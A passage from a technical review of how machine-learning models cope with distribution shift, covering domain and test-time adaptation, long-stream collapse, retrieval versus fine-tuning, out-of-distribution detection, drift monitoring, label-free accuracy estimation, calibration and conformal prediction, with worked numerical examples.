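Sun and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. The model first solves problems given as text, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. They then pair each solution with an image of the same problem and train the model to produce the solution from the image. If z is the image and s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the solution, the training loss is

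−Σ ln p(sₜ | z, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

The solutions contain intermediate steps, so the model learns to write them for images as well. Training changes only a small set of weights added to the language model and leaves the vision encoder fixed.

Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of new GSM8K problems from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its text accuracy stayed at about 94%. InternVL3-8B's gap between text and image accuracy fell from 35.5 points to 0.2. The gains carried over to other subjects, as training on GSM8K also raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on images of MMLU questions from 33.9% to 68.0%. Such large gains without any change to the vision encoder are the best evidence that these models could already read the images. However, the training images had the same kind of artificial layout as the test images, so the result does not show that the remedy would work for handwriting.

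*TokenSwap*'s remedy is to mix pictures into text during training. Hua and colleagues took 116,722 instructions with their answers, replaced words in the instructions with pictures and left the answers unchanged. They also trained a second model on the same examples without pictures, to separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the extra data.

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | Gap |
|---|---|
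| Standard data only | 23.2 points |
| Same data plus text instructions | 26.8 points |
| Same data plus instructions with pictures | 16.7 points |

More text alone widened the gap, while the version with pictures narrowed it without lowering text accuracy. On a second model, InternVL3-8B, the method raised accuracy with pictures from 43.8% to 51.8% and narrowed the gap from 30.3 to 23.0 points.

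Most of the gap remains in both models, whereas self-distillation almost eliminated it. The two results come from different tests, so they do not show that self-distillation is the better method. Self-distillation restored a skill that the models already had with text, while *TokenSwap*'s training has to teach models to connect pictures with the right words. The effect of *TokenSwap*'s training also depends on the type of image. Training on images of written words raised accuracy in reading them from 90.0% to 92.7%, but slightly lowered accuracy on questions with ordinary pictures, from 44.7% to 43.9%.

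## Adapting a model after training

Once a new hospital starts sending films, developers have something that domain generalization does without: examples from the domain where the model will work. The films have no labels, but they still show how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Adaptation methods differ in what they need and when they need it:

| Method | Original training data | New inputs | Other requirements |
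|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Needed | A collection before use | None |
| Self-training | Not needed | A collection before use | None |
| Recomputed statistics | Not needed | Only those that arrive in use | Normalization layers in the network |
| Test-time training | Not needed | Only those that arrive in use | An additional task in the original training |
| Tent | Not needed | Only those that arrive in use | Normalization layers in the network |

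### Learning from unlabelled target data

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three connected networks. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of features, a label predictor uses the features to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which domain the input came from. The extractor has to help the label predictor and mislead the domain classifier:

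min over θ_f and θ_y, max over θ_d, of L_label(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_domain(θ_f, θ_d).

Here θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the weights of the three networks. L_label is the loss on the labelled training examples, and L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on inputs from both domains.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier lets ordinary training software handle both aims at once. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) explains that this layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back. Suppose that relying more on the colour of a tissue stain would lower the label loss by 0.2 and the domain loss by 0.5. With λ = 1, the extractor's objective would rise by 0.3 (−0.2 + 0.5), so training reduces the reliance on colour. With λ = 0.1, the objective would fall by 0.15 (−0.2 + 0.05), so training increases that reliance.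 Developers discard the domain classifier after training.

Ganin and colleagues derive the method from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, so, like the bound, it depends on one classifier being able to do well in both domains. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports the further criticism that a single domain classifier compares whole domains and ignores the groups within them. Training could then align cats in one domain with dogs in the other, as in the earlier example where alignment reversed the labels.

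In self-training, the model predicts a label for every new input, keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and trains on them as if they were correct. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 films from a new hospital pass the threshold and 95% of those predictions are right. The model then gains 3,800 correct examples, but it also trains on 200 of its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

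Both methods require collecting inputs from the new domain before the model goes into use. Piratla points out that this is impractical in health care when the shift is between patients, because nobody can collect data from every future patient. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) states that the adapted model is effective only for the domain the developers prepared for.

### Recomputing normalization statistics

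The remaining methods adapt the model while it is in use. The simplest changes only the batch normalization layers found in many image networks, which rescale each feature channel:

x′ = γ (x − μ) / σ + β.

The model learns γ and β during training. μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which normally come from the training data. Test-time normalization calculates them from the incoming batch instead.

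Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so a value of 12 was normalized to (12 − 10)/2 = 1 before being multiplied by γ. Fog halves every value and adds 8, which turns 12 into 14. Normalizing with the training statistics now gives (14 − 10)/2 = 2, so the later layers receive a value that would normally come from a different image. The channel's mean in fog is 13 and its standard deviation is 1, so normalizing with these statistics gives (14 − 13)/1 = 1, as before. The correction is exact here because the fog only shifts and rescales the channel.

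### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the network a second task that needs no human labels. Software rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The two tasks share the early layers and have separate later ones. The method then works as follows:

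1. Train the network on both tasks with the original labelled data.
2. When a new image arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies of it.
3. Take ten small training steps on the rotation task, changing the shared layers.
4. Classify the image with the changed layers, then discard the changes.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, so it can learn from everything it has received so far.

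Better rotation predictions help classification only if the two tasks call for similar changes to the shared layers. If ℓₘ is the classification loss and ℓₛ the rotation loss, a step of size η on the rotation task changes the classification loss by about

−η ∇ℓₘ · ∇ℓₛ,

which is a reduction only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In a test on video frames, accuracy rose from 42.4% for the same network without updates to 45.2%. For ships it rose from 66.7% to 77.8% and for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but for aeroplanes it stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how meaningful the rotation task is for each class. It would probably be a poor choice for microscope slides, which have no natural upright position.

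On CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption severity, the online version of test-time training had a lower error than a domain adaptation method with the same rotation task on 13 of 15 corruption types. This is surprising because the domain adaptation method had the entire unlabelled test set in advance. Sun and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation has to find features that suit both the training and test distributions, whereas test-time training can forget the training distribution.

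### Tent and the flaw in entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, need no additional task and no change to the original training. Their method recomputes the normalization statistics and then adjusts γ and β, less than 1% of the network's parameters, to make its predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the classes. After each batch, Tent takes one step that reduces the average entropy, and the change takes effect from the next batch. On corrupted images, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right.

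However, entropy does not depend on the correct label. If a prediction for two classes moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), its entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 whether or not the first class is right. The ordinary training loss, −ln of the probability of the correct class, distinguishes the two cases:

| | Entropy | Loss if the first class is right | Loss if the second class is right |
|---|---|---|---|
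| Before, (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| After, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. They try to prevent this by adjusting parameters that all images in a batch share. This does not rule out a useless solution, because a network that labels every image "dog" with complete certainty also has zero entropy.

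On ImageNet-C, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. The next table gives errors from the same paper. The first two columns show results on the most severe corruptions, and the third shows results for networks trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers to handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
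| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% | 18.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 18.3% | 38.9% | 15.0% |
| Additional tasks on both domains | 16.7% | 47.0% | 11.1% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% | 45.0% | – |
| Recomputed statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| Self-training | 15.7% | 41.2% | – |
| Tent, one pass | 14.3% | 37.3% | 10.0% |

Recomputing the normalization statistics provides 23.5 of Tent's 26.5 points of improvement on CIFAR-10. Self-training also includes this step, and training on the model's own labels adds only 1.6 points to it, while Tent's entropy objective adds only 3. The order of the other methods is less certain, because domain adaptation with additional tasks beats test-time training on CIFAR-10 in the Tent comparison, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite.

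In the reverse direction, from handwriting to house numbers, Tent raised the network's error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while training with additional tasks on both domains gave an error of 38.7%. The network was already wrong on most house numbers before Tent adapted it, so making it more confident mostly reinforced its mistakes.

### Small batches and changing class frequencies

A small batch gives poor estimates of μ and σ. The mean of n independent values is typically off by σ/√n, which is an eighth of a standard deviation for 64 values and half of one for 4. Each image contributes many values to each channel, but they are correlated, so they improve the estimates less than the same number of independent values would. Sun and colleagues' method adapts to copies of a single image, so they avoided batch normalization.

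A change in class frequencies can make adaptation harmful even with a large batch. Suppose a feature averages 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the classifier flags anyone above 0. Half the patients in training were ill, so the overall mean was 0, and the classifier mistakenly flagged about 2% of healthy patients. At a screening clinic where 5% are ill, the mean is −0.9. Adaptation subtracts this mean, which moves the average healthy patient from −1 to −0.1, just below the cut-off, and the classifier then flags about 42% of healthy patients. The films of ill and healthy patients look the same as before, so the adaptation alone caused the increase.

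The original experiments could not reveal this problem. Sun and colleagues shuffled their test images, as did Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, so the mix of classes stayed roughly constant. Footage from a camera that films sheep all morning and cars all afternoon would be a much harder test.

### Long streams

If a model keeps learning from its own predictions, each mistake can make the next one more likely. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested this on streams of 7.5 million images. They applied two ImageNet-C corruptions to every image and gradually made one stronger and the other weaker, then moved on to the next pair. They chose the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would be about equally accurate throughout the stream, which meant that a drop in accuracy over time had to come from the adaptation.

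All but one of the published methods that kept updating the network's weights eventually did worse than a network without adaptation. The table compares average accuracy on an older benchmark of 750,000 images and on the medium-difficulty version of the new one. EATA refines Tent by ignoring uncertain or repetitive predictions and keeping the weights close to their original values. ETA is the same method without the limit on the weights.

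| Method | Older, shorter stream | New, longer stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| ETA's objective with periodic resets | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA appears to be one of the best methods on the shorter stream but fails almost completely on the longer one. The method in the last row, which Press and colleagues call RDumb, uses the same objective but restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. This change raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. Resetting also helped a vision transformer, which scored 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with resets. On two other networks, EATA beat RDumb by less than half a point.

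*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no fixed interval is likely to suit every stream. It also reports collapse on shifts other than corruptions, including a change of artistic style. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model only when its predictions drift too far, which raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points over fixed resets. Each of those tests covered one million images, so they provide weaker evidence about very long streams than the original experiment does.

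### Vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so developers can adapt the descriptions without changing the image network. An early method, TPT, makes 64 altered versions of one image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to reduce the entropy of their average prediction. It then discards the change. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) distinguishes such prompt-based methods from cache-based ones, which store features of earlier images and compare new images with them.

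*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods under the same conditions on 15 datasets and found little improvement over TPT. It also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy. The table gives averages over ten datasets, which cover subjects such as aircraft models, flowers and satellite images. TDA, BoostAdapter and ECALP use earlier images from the stream, and C-TPT is a version of TPT meant to preserve calibration.

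| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 55.8% | 5.7 points |
| TPT | 57.8% | 11.3 points |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 6.6 points |
| TDA | 58.1% | 9.2 points |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 17.3 points |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 32.2 points |

ECALP gains 3.5 points of accuracy, but its confidence becomes almost useless for judging whether a prediction is right. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, it was right 22.3% of the time with a calibration error of 75.8 points, which suggests an average confidence of about 98%. With confidence that high, a hospital that sends only uncertain cases to a doctor would send hardly any.

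The size of the gains also depends on the model and the images. With SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, most methods that adapt to one image at a time lowered average accuracy on the ten datasets. On ImageNet-A, however, one of these methods raised accuracy from 45.1% to 61.8%.

Another weakness of methods that store earlier images is that one user's inputs can affect another's predictions. When Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream, one method's accuracy on ordinary satellite images fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, below the 23.1% that CLIP achieved without adaptation. They suspect that the method stored some of the adversarial images as typical examples of a class.

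The benchmark covers only image classification, and later work has not always used broader tests. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ImageNet, the same four ImageNet variants and the same ten other datasets.

### Updating language models during use

A language model can train on its prompt, because each token is a label for the text before it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method that updates some of a model's weights as the model processes a long text. The method raised four models' scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, a test of how well models use long prompts. On questions about long real documents, the gains were 5.6 and 3.7 points for two models.

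These gains show that a model can make better use of the text in front of it, but not that it will remember a fact once the text is gone. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and memory and found that most of the evidence was about using text that was still present. To test memory directly, they gave three Qwen3 models sentences containing invented access codes, made one training update on each sentence, removed the sentence and asked for the code.

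The updates made the correct codes more probable, but no model produced one in its 48 questions. This can happen because a model normally returns its most probable answer. If the probability of the correct code doubles from 1% to 2%, the loss falls by 0.69, about as much as in the experiment, but another answer is still far more likely.

A stronger update of the smallest model raised recall to 72.9%, or 54.2% when the question was worded differently. It also damaged unrelated knowledge, reducing the share of control questions on which the model's behaviour remained intact from 97.9% to 9.7%. A developer who reports only recall would miss this damage. The experiment used simple updates, so a better method might avoid the trade-off, and it measured recall on sets of only 48 questions.

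Song and colleagues also stored the sentences outside the model and searched them for each question. This retrieval method found and used the right sentence in all 48 easy cases. The top search result was wrong in all 48 cases where the collection contained misleading sentences with similar wording, and in all 24 cases where it contained both an old and a corrected code.

### The case for retrieval, tools and deferral

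Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that there are some inputs a model can't handle however it is adjusted. They call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling and name two kinds of input above it: questions about facts that are neither in the weights nor in the data available during use, and tasks that require exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. For these, a system would have to look up a document, use a tool or pass the question to a person.

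The argument about facts is sound if the update uses only unlabelled inputs. Suppose someone asks which of two candidates won an election held after the model was trained. As with the children's ward, the available data are the same whichever candidate won, so no update based on them can be right in both cases.

But an update can supply a missing fact if its training data include that fact. For example, developers could train the model on a news report about the election. Some methods combine retrieval with training. *Reproducibility Report* (2025) examines one that retrieves similar texts and updates the model on them before it answers. The system needs outside information, which can enter through either the prompt or the weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues prefer retrieval because fine-tuning is slow and expensive and can interfere with existing knowledge. The damage that Song and colleagues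 measured supports the concern about interference.

The formal part of the paper adds little to this. Wang, Liu and colleagues claim a proof of the ceiling in the abstract, but the main text offers an "argument sketch", and they acknowledge that a rigorous version would need more precise definitions. They count an input as within reach if the model would answer it correctly under some feasible setting of its weights. Read literally, this includes the election question, because a small update could produce either name, but the developer has no way to choose between the updates. The second formal result is that a model with outside resources can handle everything it can handle alone, plus whatever the resources make possible. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this proposition "tautological by design".

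They also respond to seven objections, the first of which is that larger models will solve the problem. They correctly reply that scaling cannot provide a fact that did not exist during training, but this argument does not apply to exact computation. For exact computation, they rely mainly on experiments from 2023, which are weak evidence about models that can work through a calculation in writing.

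They partly concede the second objection, that retrieval and tools create new failures, but reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output. Inspection helps only if someone does it, and even then an outdated access code looks the same as a current one. They fully concede another objection, that their approach leaves out some ways of improving the model itself, such as training on varied data, which happens before the system is in use.

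Two more objections are that the proposal merely renames existing techniques and that it is too broad to be useful across text, images and graphs. The reply to both is that a system must diagnose the type of shift, choose a response, use outside resources when needed and check the result, with different methods for each type of data. The design is clear, but few existing systems meet all four requirements, which is another of the objections. The evidence therefore comes from systems that meet only some of them, and Wang, Liu and colleagues leave open whether current retrieval systems outperform fine-tuned models.

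The last objection is that such a system would be too slow. They answer that it can handle familiar inputs quickly and start the longer process only when it detects an unfamiliar one. But they also stress that language models often give fluent, confident and wrong answers when they lack the relevant facts. A detector that relies on the model's confidence will miss many of the questions for which the system most needs to consult a document, a tool or a person.

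## Detecting shift and estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to pass unfamiliar films to a doctor, or to stop using a classifier that has become worse, must first detect these problems. True diagnoses often arrive late or never, so many methods use the films alone. They address three questions: whether one film is unusual, whether the stream of films has changed, and how often the classifier is now wrong. The answers can differ. A knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier by mistake is unusual even if the stream has not changed. A new scanner may alter every film slightly without causing more errors. If radiologists start to count faint shadows as pneumonia, the classifier's error rate rises even though the films stay the same.

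### Scores for unusual inputs

A detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Most scores come from the classifier itself. Its last layer computes a number z_c, called a logit, for each class c, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Three scores are common:

- maximum confidence, the largest p(c|x), which should be low for unusual inputs
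- energy, −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which should be high for them
- Mahalanobis distance, min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c), which should also be high

In the last formula, h is the list of features that enters the final layer, μ_c is its average for class c in training, and S describes how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 0.5 from the average adds 0.25 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but 25 if it is 0.1. Energy uses information that softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same confidence as logits of 2 and 0, about 88%, but the energy is −10.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second.

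*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores based on logits or feature distances do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to assign, and distances measure how unusual the features are. A network that has only learned to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck. In one experiment with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network's training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

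They also tested 14 ImageNet models, with thresholds that let 95% of ordinary ImageNet images pass. With scores based on logits, more than 60% of the images from other datasets passed on average. Conversely, many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier has good reason to be unsure about them. The scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

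Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector is for. BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI, was 96.3% accurate on that dataset, and the detector accepted over 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so many of the confident predictions may have been right. A user who only wants to avoid wrong answers has no reason to reject those that were, and would find low confidence on a photograph with several objects a useful warning.

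Better tuning would not solve the problem that Li and colleagues describe. Even a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets, though a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features. Using only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar data, and directions chosen for one dataset worked less well on others.

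Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. One network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

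A detector also can't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs by estimating how common they are in the training data. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The value −2 is rarer among familiar inputs than the value 1, so a detector based on rarity would flag it first. Yet −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one, while 1 is equally likely under both. The detector should instead use the ratio of the two probabilities, but developers rarely know the distribution of unfamiliar inputs in advance.

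### Tests for a changed stream

With many inputs, developers can compare whole distributions. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested several ways to do this on images. The one that worked best overall compares the classifier's outputs:

1. Run the classifier on held-out images from the training distribution and on new images.
2. For each of the K classes, compare the two sets of predicted probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|, where F(z) and G(z) are the shares of probabilities up to z.
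3. Raise an alarm if any of the K tests has a p-value below 0.05/K, which limits the overall rate of false alarms to 5%.

The test on outputs detected 47% of simulated shifts from 100 new images, although the outputs contain far less information than the images. A test on the raw pixels detected 36%, and a classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79%, 72% and 67%. The next table gives the share of runs in which the test on outputs detected a shift, averaged over changes that affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images.

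| Change to the new images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Small rotation, movement or zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Large rotation, movement or zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |

An alarm does not mean that the model is less accurate on the new data. On a collection of objects photographed from all sides, the test detected that the new images came from angles absent from the training data, but the classifier was just as accurate on them. The test even raised an alarm when it compared the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

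Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. With ten classes, the largest gap has to reach about 0.24 to trigger an alarm when each sample has 100 images, but only about 0.024 when each has 10,000. To find out whether a detected change matters, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on those. This needs few labels, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual images. If only a tenth of the stream has changed, accuracy on the whole stream may be much higher.

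### Alarms for harmful change only

Continuous monitoring raises the chance of a false alarm. If someone runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this problem and also ignore harmless shifts. Their method monitors the error itself, so it needs true labels for at least some predictions, though these may arrive late. It calculates an upper confidence limit U for the error on the original distribution and, after t labelled examples from use, a lower limit L_t for the error there. It raises an alarm when

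L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The limit L_t is wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose the measured error is 8%, U is 2.5 points higher and ε is 5 points. The alarm then sounds once the data show that the error in use exceeds 15.5%.

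In a test on altered MNIST digits, the only change that consistently triggered the alarm was moving the digit within the image, although that change would probably trouble people the least.

When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to react. If a classifier is wrong on 8% of its first 10,000 films and on 30% of those that follow, the average passes 15.5% only after about 5,200 more films. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, so δ has to be 0.0001 to guarantee an average of at least 10,000 steps.

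*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in error is larger. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors the average error over time while limiting false alarms. Its second aim is to keep the delay before a correct alarm short.

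### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If no labels arrive at all, developers can still try to estimate the error from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose the error on labelled validation data is 8%. The method works as follows:

1. Give every validation example a score, such as maximum confidence or negative entropy.
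2. Choose the threshold that 8% of these scores fall below.
3. Count how many new inputs score below the same threshold. If 21% do, predict an error of 21%.

The model can be right on some inputs below the threshold and wrong on some above it. Of 1,000 validation films, 80 fall below the threshold, and perhaps 50 of those are wrong. The other 30 of the model's 80 errors are then above the threshold, and they balance the 30 correct predictions below it. The estimate stays exact under shift if these two counts remain equal. Suppose 210 of 1,000 new films fall below the threshold and the model gets 90 of those right. If 90 errors lie above the threshold, the true error is 21%, as predicted. If the model now makes 190 confident errors above the threshold, the true error is 31%, but ATC still predicts 21%.

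The table compares ATC with two simpler estimates. One estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence, and the other estimates error as the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree. The figures are average differences between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet classes into broader ones. "New kinds" means the test images show subclasses absent from training.

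| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, same kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is the best of the three methods in every row, but it is unreliable on new kinds of inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy estimation, like adaptation, cannot work for every shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, the inputs determine its accuracy only if they also determine the correct p(y|x).

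The estimated error can depend on which type of shift is assumed. Suppose half the patients in the development data are ill. A shadow appears on 80% of ill patients' films and 10% of healthy patients' films, and a classifier flags every film with a shadow. In use, the share of films with a shadow falls from 45% to 17%. Under label shift, 10% of patients are now ill and the error is 11%. Under covariate shift, the error is 17%, and the unlabelled films provide no evidence for choosing between the two figures.

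### How the estimators rank models

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for estimating accuracy without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between the scores a method gave the models and their true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order.

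ATC, neighbourhood invariance, agreement between models, and COTT did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same when the image is changed slightly, and COTT compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the validation data.

| Dataset | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
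| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FMoW, later years and other regions | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

ATC exceeded 0.7, the level Yu and colleagues count as effective, on 19 of the 29 datasets, and agreement exceeded it on 20. But on Camelyon17, a developer who used agreement to choose between models would tend to pick the worse ones. In-distribution accuracy was also a poor guide to accuracy at the new hospital on this dataset.

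COTT probably reverses the rankings for the worst groups because it estimates lower accuracy when a model's mix of predicted labels differs from the mix in the validation data. Every bird in the worst Waterbirds group is a waterbird, so a model that labels them all correctly produces a very different mix and gets a low estimate. For other methods, Yu and colleagues suspect that the problem is overconfidence. For instance, networks that have learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classify blond men as not blond.

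Garg and colleagues report how far estimated accuracy is from true accuracy in percentage points, which these correlations don't measure. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 15 points still gets a perfect rank correlation. Such a method could help a hospital choose between two classifiers, but not decide whether either is safe to use.

### Calibration and abstention

The average confidence figures in Garg and colleagues' table are also evidence about calibration, because the difference between confidence and accuracy would be close to zero if the models were well calibrated. Garg and colleagues had first applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by a number T chosen on validation data. With T = 2, logits of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 88% instead of 98%, while the predicted class stays the same. Even after this correction, average confidence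 differed from accuracy by 26 points on new kinds of living things. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for the finding that networks calibrated on their original data are seldom calibrated on a new domain.

This matters for abstention, in which the model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 films wrong, and 56 of these errors are among the 200 films below the threshold. If a doctor reads those 200, the classifier's error on the rest is 24/800, or 3%. After a shift, it gets 210 of 1,000 films wrong. Now 250 films fall below the same threshold, but they include only 90 of the errors, so the error on the rest is 120/750, or 16%. This error rate has risen fivefold even though the doctor reads more films than before.

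The meaning of "confidence" is less clear for language models. A model can often phrase the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording understates its confidence in the answer. Developers can also ask the model to state how sure it is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses these stated levels separately from calibration. A threshold on either kind of confidence would still miss confident wrong answers.

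### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A basic version needs n labelled calibration examples that the model did not train on:

1. For each example, calculate the score 1 − p(y|x), where y is the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
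3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The set then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the 900 smallest with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, though a poor model will return large sets. If the cut-off is 0.7, a film with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 receives both labels, and the hospital can pass it to a doctor.

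The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. Coverage could be 33% for a group that makes up 5% of patients and 93% for the rest. If that group becomes more common, overall coverage falls, because the new examples no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a closely related method on CIFAR-10 images with added fog. For each image, they built a set of possible labels designed to miss the correct one at most 10% of the time, then checked whether fog raised the miss rate by a further 5 percentage points. Only the heaviest of three fog levels consistently did so. Fog was less harmful when they used larger sets, designed to miss the correct label at most 5% of the time.

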